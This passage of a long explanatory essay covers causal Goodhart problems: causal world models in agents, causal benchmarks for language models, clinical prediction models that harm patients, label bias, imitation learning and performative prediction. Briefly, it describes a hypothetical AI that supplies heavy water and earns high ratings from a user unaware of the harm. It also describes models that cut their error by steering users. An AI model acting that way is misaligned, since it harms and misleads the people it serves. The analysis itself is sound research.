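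Switching from DQN to A2C changed all of these features at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A clearer test would give DQN its previous action as an extra input and change nothing else. Ashton concedes that this might solve the problem but doubts it would be enough in real applications, where hidden causes may have effects that last longer than any history an agent can store.

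*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent whose environment has hidden variables needs memory to do well on average at tasks that depend on telling different histories apart. The chance of sun is 82% after a real high reading but 50% after a forced one, so a dog that must predict the weather after both needs to remember which it has seen. The A2C dog did not need memory because its strategy never produced a forced reading.

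### Would a more capable learner discover the causes by itself?

Ashton used small neural networks on a toy problem, and a more capable learner might not make the same mistake. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a similar result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. If an agent keeps making good decisions after a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned a causal model of that environment, whatever its design or training.

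Suppose somebody changes the environment and tells the dog what has changed before it chooses its clothes. If they have made the pressure high, the dog should leave its coat at home. If they have only forced the barometer to read high, it should ignore the reading. A dog that chooses correctly in both cases is treating the pressure, not the reading, as a cause of the weather.

The dog's choices also contain information about how strong the causes are. Suppose somebody sets the pressure to high with probability q and to low otherwise. With Ashton's rewards, the best choice switches from coat to no coat when q reaches about 0.41. If the weather followed the pressure 80% of the time instead of 90%, the switch would come at about 0.38. The proof reconstructs the causal graph and its probabilities from many such switching points, for many combinations of changes. In almost all tasks of the kind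 Richens and Everitt consider, this recovers every variable that influences the agent's score, including those the agent can't see.

The exact result holds for an agent that always makes the best decision. The model recovered from an imperfect agent is approximate and may leave out weak causal links. When the agent falls only slightly short of the best possible score, the model's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

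The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, since otherwise an agent could succeed without knowing anything about it.
- The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would have learned only part of the causal model.
- The agent's decision must not change the parts of the environment that affect its score. Choosing a coat meets this condition because a coat doesn't change the weather. Most reinforcement learning tasks don't meet it, because actions change what happens later.

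Richens and Everitt think they could drop the last assumption. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper on this case, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

The theorem shows that robust learners have already discovered causes, not that capable learners will discover them. An agent can score very well under the conditions of its training while relying on correlations, and this doesn't show in its score until conditions change. Richens and Everitt also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model if its training data fit several. The hospital records described earlier are an example. In such cases, greater ability alone doesn't help, and the agent needs experiments or further assumptions.

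### What agents with long-range goals must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a later theorem about agents whose actions do change their environment. These agents can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of smaller ones. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can extract a world model from them, meaning estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

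The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it might aim for an action to have a certain result at most k times in 100 attempts, or for it to happen more than k times. A competent agent chooses whichever is likelier. If it switches from one to the other when k is about 30, the action has that result about 30% of the time. The error in an estimate obtained this way is at most:

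√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ limits how often the agent fails compared with the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.24 for goals of 11 steps but only 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. So an agent that succeeds at longer goals must have a more accurate model. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank at about the predicted rate as goals got longer, even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

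Richens and colleagues also prove that a short-sighted agent doesn't need a world model. If an agent cares only about the state that immediately follows its action, it can act perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities. Short-sightedness is therefore directly linked to ignoring causality, because training on immediate results doesn't require an agent to learn how its environment works. The agent may still learn a world model for some other reason.

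Even an accurate world model of this kind can leave out what causes what. Suppose an agent knows how likely each combination of pressure and reading is after each of its actions. It can plan perfectly without knowing whether the pressure drives the reading or the reverse. It would need to know this only if somebody else changed one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

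Their proof also assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, which Ashton's dog can't. Nayebi relaxes this assumption and requires good performance only on average. He shows that when the agent does see everything, the recovered model describes the effects of interventions, since choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. But the model doesn't settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a walk that ended in rain would have been dry if the dog had waited.

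### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and while learning from it they read about many interventions but carry out few themselves. They did poorly on early tests of causal reasoning. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) describes one from 2023, Corr2Cause, which asks which causal conclusions follow from a list of correlations. Seventeen models did little better than guessing. Models with extra training on such questions scored well, but their scores fell sharply when the testers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

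Those models are several generations old. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that large models had achieved the best accuracy on some other causal benchmarks, though researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning causally or recalling familiar facts. A model trained on text that says smoking causes cancer can answer correctly that it does, even if it can't work out an unfamiliar cause from data.

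More recent tests are designed to rule out recall. *METER* (2026) removed questions that models could answer without reading the accompanying text. Irrelevant details easily distracted the tested models when they looked for causal relations, and on harder questions their answers often didn't follow from the text. *CCRV-Bench* (2026) tested 14 models that handle both images and text on a baseline set of causal questions and on a version with added constraints. The constraints lowered the average score for identifying a causal relation in an image by 12.7 points. The largest drop, 22.3 points, was in predicting the result of an intervention, the skill that matters most for avoiding causal Goodhart.

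Other experiments let models intervene. In one common task, borrowed from research on children, participants choose which objects to try in order to learn which ones activate a machine. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a 2025 finding that language-model agents could reliably work out the rule when either of two objects was enough, but not when the machine needed both. Human adults have a similar bias, but young children don't seem to. An agent that can experiment may therefore still fail if it doesn't consider the right explanations.

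All of these tests measure how well a model answers causal questions. A model that does well on them could still act on a misleading correlation when no one has prompted it to think about causes.

### Knowing the causes and pursuing the goal

Causal knowledge corrects some of these failures and worsens others, depending on what the training rewards. Ashton rewarded the dog for what he actually wanted, a walk in the right clothes. The DQN dog mistakenly treated the reading as a way to get such a walk, and a dog that understood what the button did would have stopped pressing it. If Ashton had instead rewarded high readings as a proxy for good walks, a dog that understood the button would have pressed it at every opportunity without making any mistake about causes.

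Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with an accurate causal model can find the best decisions for any score that depends on the variables in the model, whether that score is the true goal or a proxy. The result applies to both versions of the game.

A system may even know more about causes than the people who set its goal. *non adversarial goodhart and ai risks* describes a person asking an AI for a glass of water. The AI knows that water also exists in a heavy form, which the person has never heard of, and supplies equal amounts of ordinary and heavy water. The person wouldn't know what was wrong with the request, and the harm might take months to appear, so they would probably rate the drink highly.

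## What goes wrong when a model of past decisions guides new ones?

Many models learn from records that people made while doing their jobs. As the hospital example showed, such a model can predict accurately as long as doctors keep to their habits, but it can still give bad advice to anyone about to decide differently.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One method learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*).

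This was true in the data because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk than the others.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model trained on records of patients who received intensive care predicts a 5% risk for asthma patients. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, deaths per 1,000 asthma patients rise from 50 to 200. The model correctly estimated the risk with intensive care, but the hospital needed to know the risk at home.

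The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because they knew how to correct the asthma error in the networks but couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home.

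Caruana and colleagues later used data from the 14,199 patients to train a model that displays the effect of each input as a graph. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression, and it showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can delete such an effect or redraw it by hand. However, the size of the correction is hard to estimate from the records because so few asthma patients went without intensive care. Deleting the asthma effect would treat asthma patients as average, which is still too optimistic if they stay at home.

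Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the uncorrected model still suits health insurers. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they normally get, and its forecast doesn't change that care.

### Risk under the usual treatment

*From algorithms to action* (2024) traces such errors to the model's assumption that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) examines three common ways of handling past treatment in the data, all of which can mislead.

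Some developers of risk models ignore the treatment that people in their data received. British doctors use QRISK3, a model that estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. Some people in its data began taking statins during those ten years. A new patient may appear to be at low risk because similar people later took the drug.

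Other developers include treatment as an input. The PREDICT model, based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, gives one example patient a five-year cardiovascular risk of 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. This difference is no reason for her to stop taking it, because doctors probably prescribed the medication to people with a history of high blood pressure. The model left out that history, which would make it a confounder, like severity in the earlier hospital table.

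Developers can also restrict the data to people who had the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data can't show how patients would have done without ECMO.

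Adding more inputs doesn't always help. A model based on the records of over 17 million British adults showed a lower risk of death from covid-19 for smokers than for non-smokers who were otherwise alike. The model adjusted for respiratory disease, which smoking can cause, so the comparison left out part of the harm from smoking. The model's developers warned against interpreting the result causally, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, the result almost led France to exclude smokers from its measures to protect vulnerable people.

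### Accurate predictions that harm patients

If a hospital followed the pneumonia model, it would soon see the mistake, because 20% of the asthma patients would die instead of the predicted 5%. In other cases, the harm from following a model can make the model look more accurate, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

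Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

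The numbers below are invented for this example. There are 100 patients in each group, and radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours but has no effect on slow-growing ones.

| | Predicted survival | Survivors when all are treated | Survivors when the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours (100) | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours (100) | 50% | 50 | 30 |
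| All patients (200) | | 120 | 100 |

For a model with only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors given the better prediction and the share of non-survivors given the worse one.

AUC before = ½ × (70/120 + 50/80) = 0.60

AUC after = ½ × (70/100 + 70/100) = 0.70

Under the policy, 20 fewer patients survive to six months, yet the model appears to have improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once it guides treatment.

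The proofs cover a simple setting with two groups of patients and a treatment that each patient either gets or doesn't. Before doctors use the model, they treat everybody or nobody. Afterwards they treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Using the model causes harm if doctors stop treating a group that benefited or start treating a group that the treatment hurts. If doctors reserve treatment for patients with good predicted outcomes, and the treatment hurts neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling, regardless of its accuracy on the old data.

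A higher AUC can also be a sign of benefit. In this setting, only one group's treatment changes, and the AUC rises when the gap between the groups' outcomes widens. Whether the wider gap is good depends on which group's treatment changed.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Previous policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | treat everybody | harm | benefit |
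| Patients with a good predicted outcome | treat nobody | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | treat everybody | benefit | harm |
| Patients at high risk | treat nobody | harm | benefit |

For example, if a hospital starts giving an effective drug to high-risk patients, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's. The model's predictions then separate the groups less well, so the drug's success lowers the model's AUC.

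Another common check is calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones. A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted 50% chance of survival, half survive. The radiotherapy model passes this check on the old data but fails after deployment, when 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive instead of the predicted 50%.

A useful model would also lose its calibration after deployment. A model calibrated on the old data predicts each group's old survival rate. If it is still calibrated after deployment, those predictions also match the new rates, so the rates haven't changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. Such a model either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where this made no difference to survival on average.

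A loss of calibration is therefore ambiguous. Survival below the prediction suggests harm, but a change in the patients or in other treatments could also cause the shortfall.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They don't identify a real hospital where this happened, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment when they expect it to be futile, a practice that would allow this kind of harm.

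### Evaluating models that change treatment

Updating a model with new data can entrench the harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients don't get ECMO, so more of them die, and the retrained model predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital can't learn this from its own data, because it no longer gives these patients ECMO.

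*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would help if some doctors had gone against the model, but not if every hospital had followed the 10% rule.

The opposite problem arises when doctors act on a model's warning and prevent what it predicted. Suppose the model predicts dangerously low blood pressure, doctors give fluids in time, and the blood pressure never drops. The useful warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* by simulating doctors who respond to a model's alerts. When the alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) appeared about 40% lower than it really was, and the share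 of alerts that were correct appeared about 65% lower.

Ansari and colleagues can correct these figures if they know how much the treatment helps. To estimate that from hospital records, they have to assume that no confounder is missing, which they can't check from the records.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC after deployment can come either from a poor model or from one that prevents the cases it predicts. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have deployed, had an AUC of only 0.63 at a large academic centre. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of hospital stays. Prevention would have to be very effective to explain the missed cases. If the model flagged 60 of every 100 patients who were going to develop sepsis, its alerts would have had to prevent 40 of those 60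 cases for the measured sensitivity to fall to one-third.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) used data from several American health systems, collected as soon as each had switched to the new model. It also compared the model's predictions with when clinicians recognised sepsis. This is useful because a correct alert can come too late to give clinicians new information, but it still doesn't measure whether patients do better with the model than without it.

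Van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues both recommend cluster-randomised trials to find out how using a model affects patients. These trials randomly assign hospitals or care teams to work with or without the model, then compare their patients' outcomes, regardless of what happens to the model's accuracy. They are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

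Official guidance has mostly focused on accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found this focus in the monitoring plans of the American and European medicines regulators. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) says that regulators call for continued monitoring without specifying how to detect a decline in performance. According to Balcarcel and colleagues, TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting on prediction models, doesn't require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its later performance. Van Geloven and colleagues want guidelines to require developers to name the treatment decision in advance and predict the outcome under each treatment option.

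Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, reject the claim that all non-causal prediction models are futile or harmful. They argue that such models are meant to estimate how likely an outcome is, which doesn't require showing what would change it. This is a good defence of a model that helps a hospital plan its staffing, but a much weaker defence of a score that decides who gets treatment, because that decision depends on what the treatment would change.

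### Predicting cost instead of need

Past decisions can also affect the label, the quantity a model learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

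The researchers examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

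The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for this gap, including poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Cost reflects both how ill people are and how much care they receive, so an accurate forecast of cost underestimates the needs of people who receive less care.

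To test the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

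Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group but had less effect on the other measures. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

The racial gap therefore came mostly from a poor label, and a better label removed most of it without any estimate of cause and effect. Choosing cost as the label did involve a causal oversight, since it ignored how access to care affects cost. But the algorithm used this biased measure to select patients. Nobody was trying to improve health by raising costs, which would be like forcing a barometer needle to change the weather.

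Even with the better label, choosing patients still relies on a separate causal assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the programme should go to the patients it would help most, which requires estimating the programme's effect. Health systems avoid this by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most. That may be wrong for someone whose illness extra appointments can't improve, and predicting chronic conditions more accurately wouldn't reveal the mistake.

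### Copying the brake light

Imitation learning trains a system to do what an expert did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the system receives recordings of what the expert saw and learns to predict what the expert did next. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates a danger of this method with two driving models. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered.

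Both models learn to predict the driver's actions well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the dashboard light is on. Suppose the driver repeatedly goes 100 video frames without braking and then brakes for 20. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A model that copies the light is wrong only in the frames where braking starts or stops, which are 2 of every 120, so it is right 98% of the time. But when it drives the car, it never begins to brake, because the light stays off until the car has braked.

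De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though it is better known as causal confusion, from their paper's title. They reproduced it in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to what the system could see, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. Systems given this extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as systems without it, or never did. In Pong, the system with the extra information was better at predicting the expert's moves on recordings it hadn't trained on, but scored worse when it played.

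They also reprint results by Wang and colleagues for two models in a realistic driving game. Only one of the models received its car's recent positions as input.

| | Prediction error on new recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Without history | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The model that was worse at prediction drove better on all three measures, although the collision counts varied widely. But history isn't always harmful. In Ashton's experiment, remembering its last action would have helped the dog tell a real barometer reading from a forced one. The dog learned from the results of its own actions, whereas a cloned driver learns only what the expert tended to do next, which is usually what the expert was already doing.

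Causal confusion can make a model fail because its own decisions change the data, whereas an ordinary shortcut fails only when something else changes the data. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them will fail on a cow on a beach, and a test with beach photographs would expose the problem in advance. Using the classifier doesn't affect where cows stand, so it keeps working on photographs of fields. The brake-light model fails as soon as it takes control, even on the roads where the expert drove, because its own actions now determine when the light comes on. The pneumonia model would similarly fail once it decided who got intensive care. Testing either model on more of the old records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the expert or the doctors made the decisions in all of them.

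To remedy this, de Haan and colleagues propose experiments. They trained one network to act with any combination of its inputs hidden, let it control the system using different combinations, and kept the combination that earned the most reward. When an expert was available, they could instead ask the expert what to do in situations where the combinations led to different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which the expert labels situations that result from the imitator's own actions.

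Researchers still disagree about what causes this failure. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes it to a mismatch between the situations in the expert's recordings and those the imitator creates for itself, rather than to causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible in the brake-light case, because under either one, a model that sees enough examples of the expert braking for a pedestrian while the light is off will learn to watch for pedestrians.

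Some newer general-purpose robot models still have this problem, tying their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignoring their instructions. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each form of the problem has so far needed either its own fix or expensive queries to an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another.

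## What happens when a system changes the people or data it is judged on?

The brake-light model fails because its own decisions determine its next inputs. Many predictions also affect the people they are about. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

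The bank's prediction helps to fulfil itself, but some predictions make themselves less accurate. If a navigation app forecasts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and the traffic gets heavier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey of performative prediction traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this needn't happen. If the outcome changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes, at least one forecast will come true even after everyone has heard it.

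Suppose the share of drivers who take a route is 80% minus half the share the app forecasts. If the app forecasts 80%, only 40% of drivers take the route. But a forecast of 53.3% comes true, because 80 − 26.7 = 53.3.

### When does retraining settle down?

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on newer data. If the app starts with a forecast of 80% and then forecasts the previous day's share each day, its forecasts run 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on. The error halves each day, and the forecasts settle at 53.3%.

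Retraining can also go on forever without settling. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise. If a model starts by forecasting 1, the outcome is 0. After retraining on that outcome, the model forecasts 0, and the outcome is 1. The forecasts keep alternating between 1 and 0, each as wrong as it can be, and collecting more data doesn't help.

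Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those settings. A model is stable if no other settings would have a lower loss (a measure of error) on D(θ), so retraining it on that data changes nothing. An optimal model has the lowest loss after deployment, when each candidate is judged on the data that it would produce.

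They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move per unit of change in the model's settings. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change with the settings or the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

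For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1, which means that raising the forecast by 1 must move the outcomes by less than 1. The app meets this condition with a sensitivity of 0.5. The example that jumps between 0 and 1 doesn't, because a tiny change in the forecast near ½ reverses the outcome.

### A wrong forecast can have a smaller error

A stable model can still be a poor one. In this illustrative example, a company publishes a forecast θ between 0 and 1. The outcome always averages 0, but its variance is (1 − θ)², so a higher forecast makes the outcomes less spread out. The expected squared error has two parts, one from the forecast missing the average and one from the spread:

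loss = θ² + (1 − θ)²

| Forecast θ | Loss from missing the average | Loss from the spread | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The data average 0 whatever forecast the company starts with, so retraining moves the forecast to 0 and keeps it there, with a loss of 1. Full optimisation gives θ = ½, with a loss of ½. The company knows that the average is 0, so this forecast is deliberately wrong, but it halves the loss by making the data easier to predict.

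Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing the loss "learning" and "steering". Learning fits the model to the data as they are, while steering changes the data so that the model does well on them. In the example, changing the forecast from 0 to ½ raises the loss on the old data from 1 to 1.25. The change in the data then lowers it by 0.75.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the stable model gives one side a 75% chance, and that side comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model gives it an 83% chance, but it then comes up only 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast still scores better because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

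Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together under certain conditions on the loss. But their bound on the distance grows in proportion to the sensitivity, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the feedback is weak. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods that directly optimise the loss after deployment. Their title refers to the fact that a stable model always looks optimal on the data that follow its own deployment. The company that forecasts 0, for example, will always find that 0 was the best forecast for the outcomes it saw.

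Moving from the stable model to the optimal one requires causal knowledge. As Perdomo and colleagues note, D(θ) is the data distribution that results from an intervention setting the model's parameters. Retraining ignores the model's effect on the data and treats each new batch as if the model had not influenced it. A company that accounts for this effect gains a reason to steer people. According to *Performative Power* (2022), a firm with enough influence can push a population towards more predictable behaviour.

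If a company deploys several versions of a model to different groups of users and keeps the one with the smallest error, it may unintentionally be choosing the version that changed its users most. The error doesn't show whether the change was good for anyone. It could fall because users' blood sugar became less variable, which is usually an improvement, or because their taste in music did, which probably isn't. Researchers have also tested whether training methods can produce models that lower their error this way without anyone choosing between versions.

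The framework is very broad, and not every case needs its methods. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the details of a situation often allow a more practical solution. For the navigation app, that might mean directly modeling how drivers respond to forecasts.

### People who adapt to a rule

Perdomo and colleagues' theory allows for any kind of change in the data. Research on strategic classification deals specifically with changes that happen because people learn how a rule works and alter their features (the facts about them that the rule uses) to get a better result. In the usual model, each person weighs the benefit of a better classification against the effort or expense of the change.

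Suppose applicants with a true credit score of 60 or more repay their loans, and anyone can add up to 5 points with tricks such as opening extra accounts. If the bank lends to everyone who scores at least 60, people with true scores between 55 and 60 get loans they can't repay. If the bank raises the cut-off to 65, only people with true scores of at least 60 can reach it, and the bank's decisions are right again. But applicants with true scores between 60 and 65 now have to use the tricks to get loans they deserved anyway.

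Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, tested a more refined defence in Kenya. Participants installed an app that recorded their phone use. According to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, they then received weekly challenges that used either a naive decision rule or one designed to resist manipulation. The manipulation-resistant rule accounted for how hard each behaviour was to change. It outperformed rules from standard supervised learning, even when participants knew exactly how it worked.

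The discussion so far treats adaptation as gaming, in which people change their classification without changing the quality the rule is meant to detect. But some people respond by improving that quality. For example, an applicant might pay off a debt, which raises both their score and their chance of repaying the next loan.

### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define a rule as encouraging improvement if the average true outcome is higher after people respond to the rule than before, and as encouraging gaming otherwise.

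Their main example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects (programs that anyone may use and modify). Contributions and skill go together in the company's data, but there are two possible reasons:

contributions → skill

skill → contributions

If contributing builds skill, applicants who contribute more in response to the rule become better engineers, but if skilled people simply contribute more, the extra contributions are gaming. Guesses about cause and effect are often wrong. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality didn't raise productivity, though it sounds as if it should.

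Their theorem shows that a method for finding rules that encourage improvement can also be used to find the direction of cause and effect. Suppose the method always finds such a rule if one exists and otherwise reports failure, and its user knows which variables are directly linked but not which causes which. To find the direction between contributions and skill, the user runs the method to look for a rule that raises skill when people can change only their contributions. The method must return a rule if contributions cause skill, and must report failure if skill causes contributions, because then no such rule exists. Repeating this for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

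Designing good incentives is therefore at least as hard as working out these causal directions, which observational data alone generally can't settle. The proof assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause would raise the average value of the effect. This holds in a large family of models in which each variable equals a function of its causes plus independent noise. The assumption fails if, for example, a cause makes an outcome more variable without changing its average.

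The theorem is about a method that works for every problem of this kind, so a company that needs only one good rule might still find it through luck, common sense or an experiment. Miller and colleagues say they have not shown that incentive design is impossible, only that it is unlikely to succeed without some causal reasoning.

A good rule can also use features that don't cause the outcome. An exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but an exam encourages learning if studying is the easiest way to get a high mark. Miller and colleagues give a formal example in which a rule based entirely on a consequence of the outcome still leads people to improve, because changing the consequence and a real cause together takes less effort than changing the consequence alone. So a designer also needs to know how much effort each kind of response takes.

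Real improvement can create a different problem, because it makes a model's old data out of date. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, extend the standard model so that true outcomes change too, and ask how to keep predictions accurate. They distinguish two kinds of feature:

- Causal features affect the outcome. If contributions build skill, an applicant who makes 20 of them to impress the company is as likely to be skilled as someone who had made 20 anyway, provided that the hidden causes of skill are unrelated to contributions. The relationship between feature and outcome survives, but applicants may crowd into a range where the company has little data.
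- Correlative features only go along with the outcome. If applicants polish their CVs, their skill stays the same, so a polished CV no longer means what it did in the old data.

A model that uses both kinds must handle both changes at once. In the standard setting, a company that knows how people will respond can find its final rule in one round of training. Horowitz and Rosenfeld show that this no longer works once outcomes change. Their method therefore learns over several rounds and can steer people into ranges where outcome data are scarce, so that the company learns more about those ranges. Their experiments used synthetic data and real data with simulated responses, so they don't show how real applicants would react.

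### A recommender that underestimates habit

A designer who expects people to change may still misjudge how much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate this with one user and a simple recommender. Each item is a number, and the user's original preference is 0.2. The recommender starts at 0. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the recommender moves in that direction by a step that shrinks over time. The designers choose only ω, the size of the first step.

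Earlier recommendations also shape what the user asks for. After t items, the user's current preference is

(α × 0.2 + sum of the items so far) / (α + t)

A smaller α makes the content more habit-forming. The true value is 5, but the designers' proxy uses 50. After five items, the user's habits account for half of the current preference, but only 9% under the proxy. The proxy is otherwise correct, including about the user's original preference.

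El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 values of ω. Across all of them, the proxy and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8.

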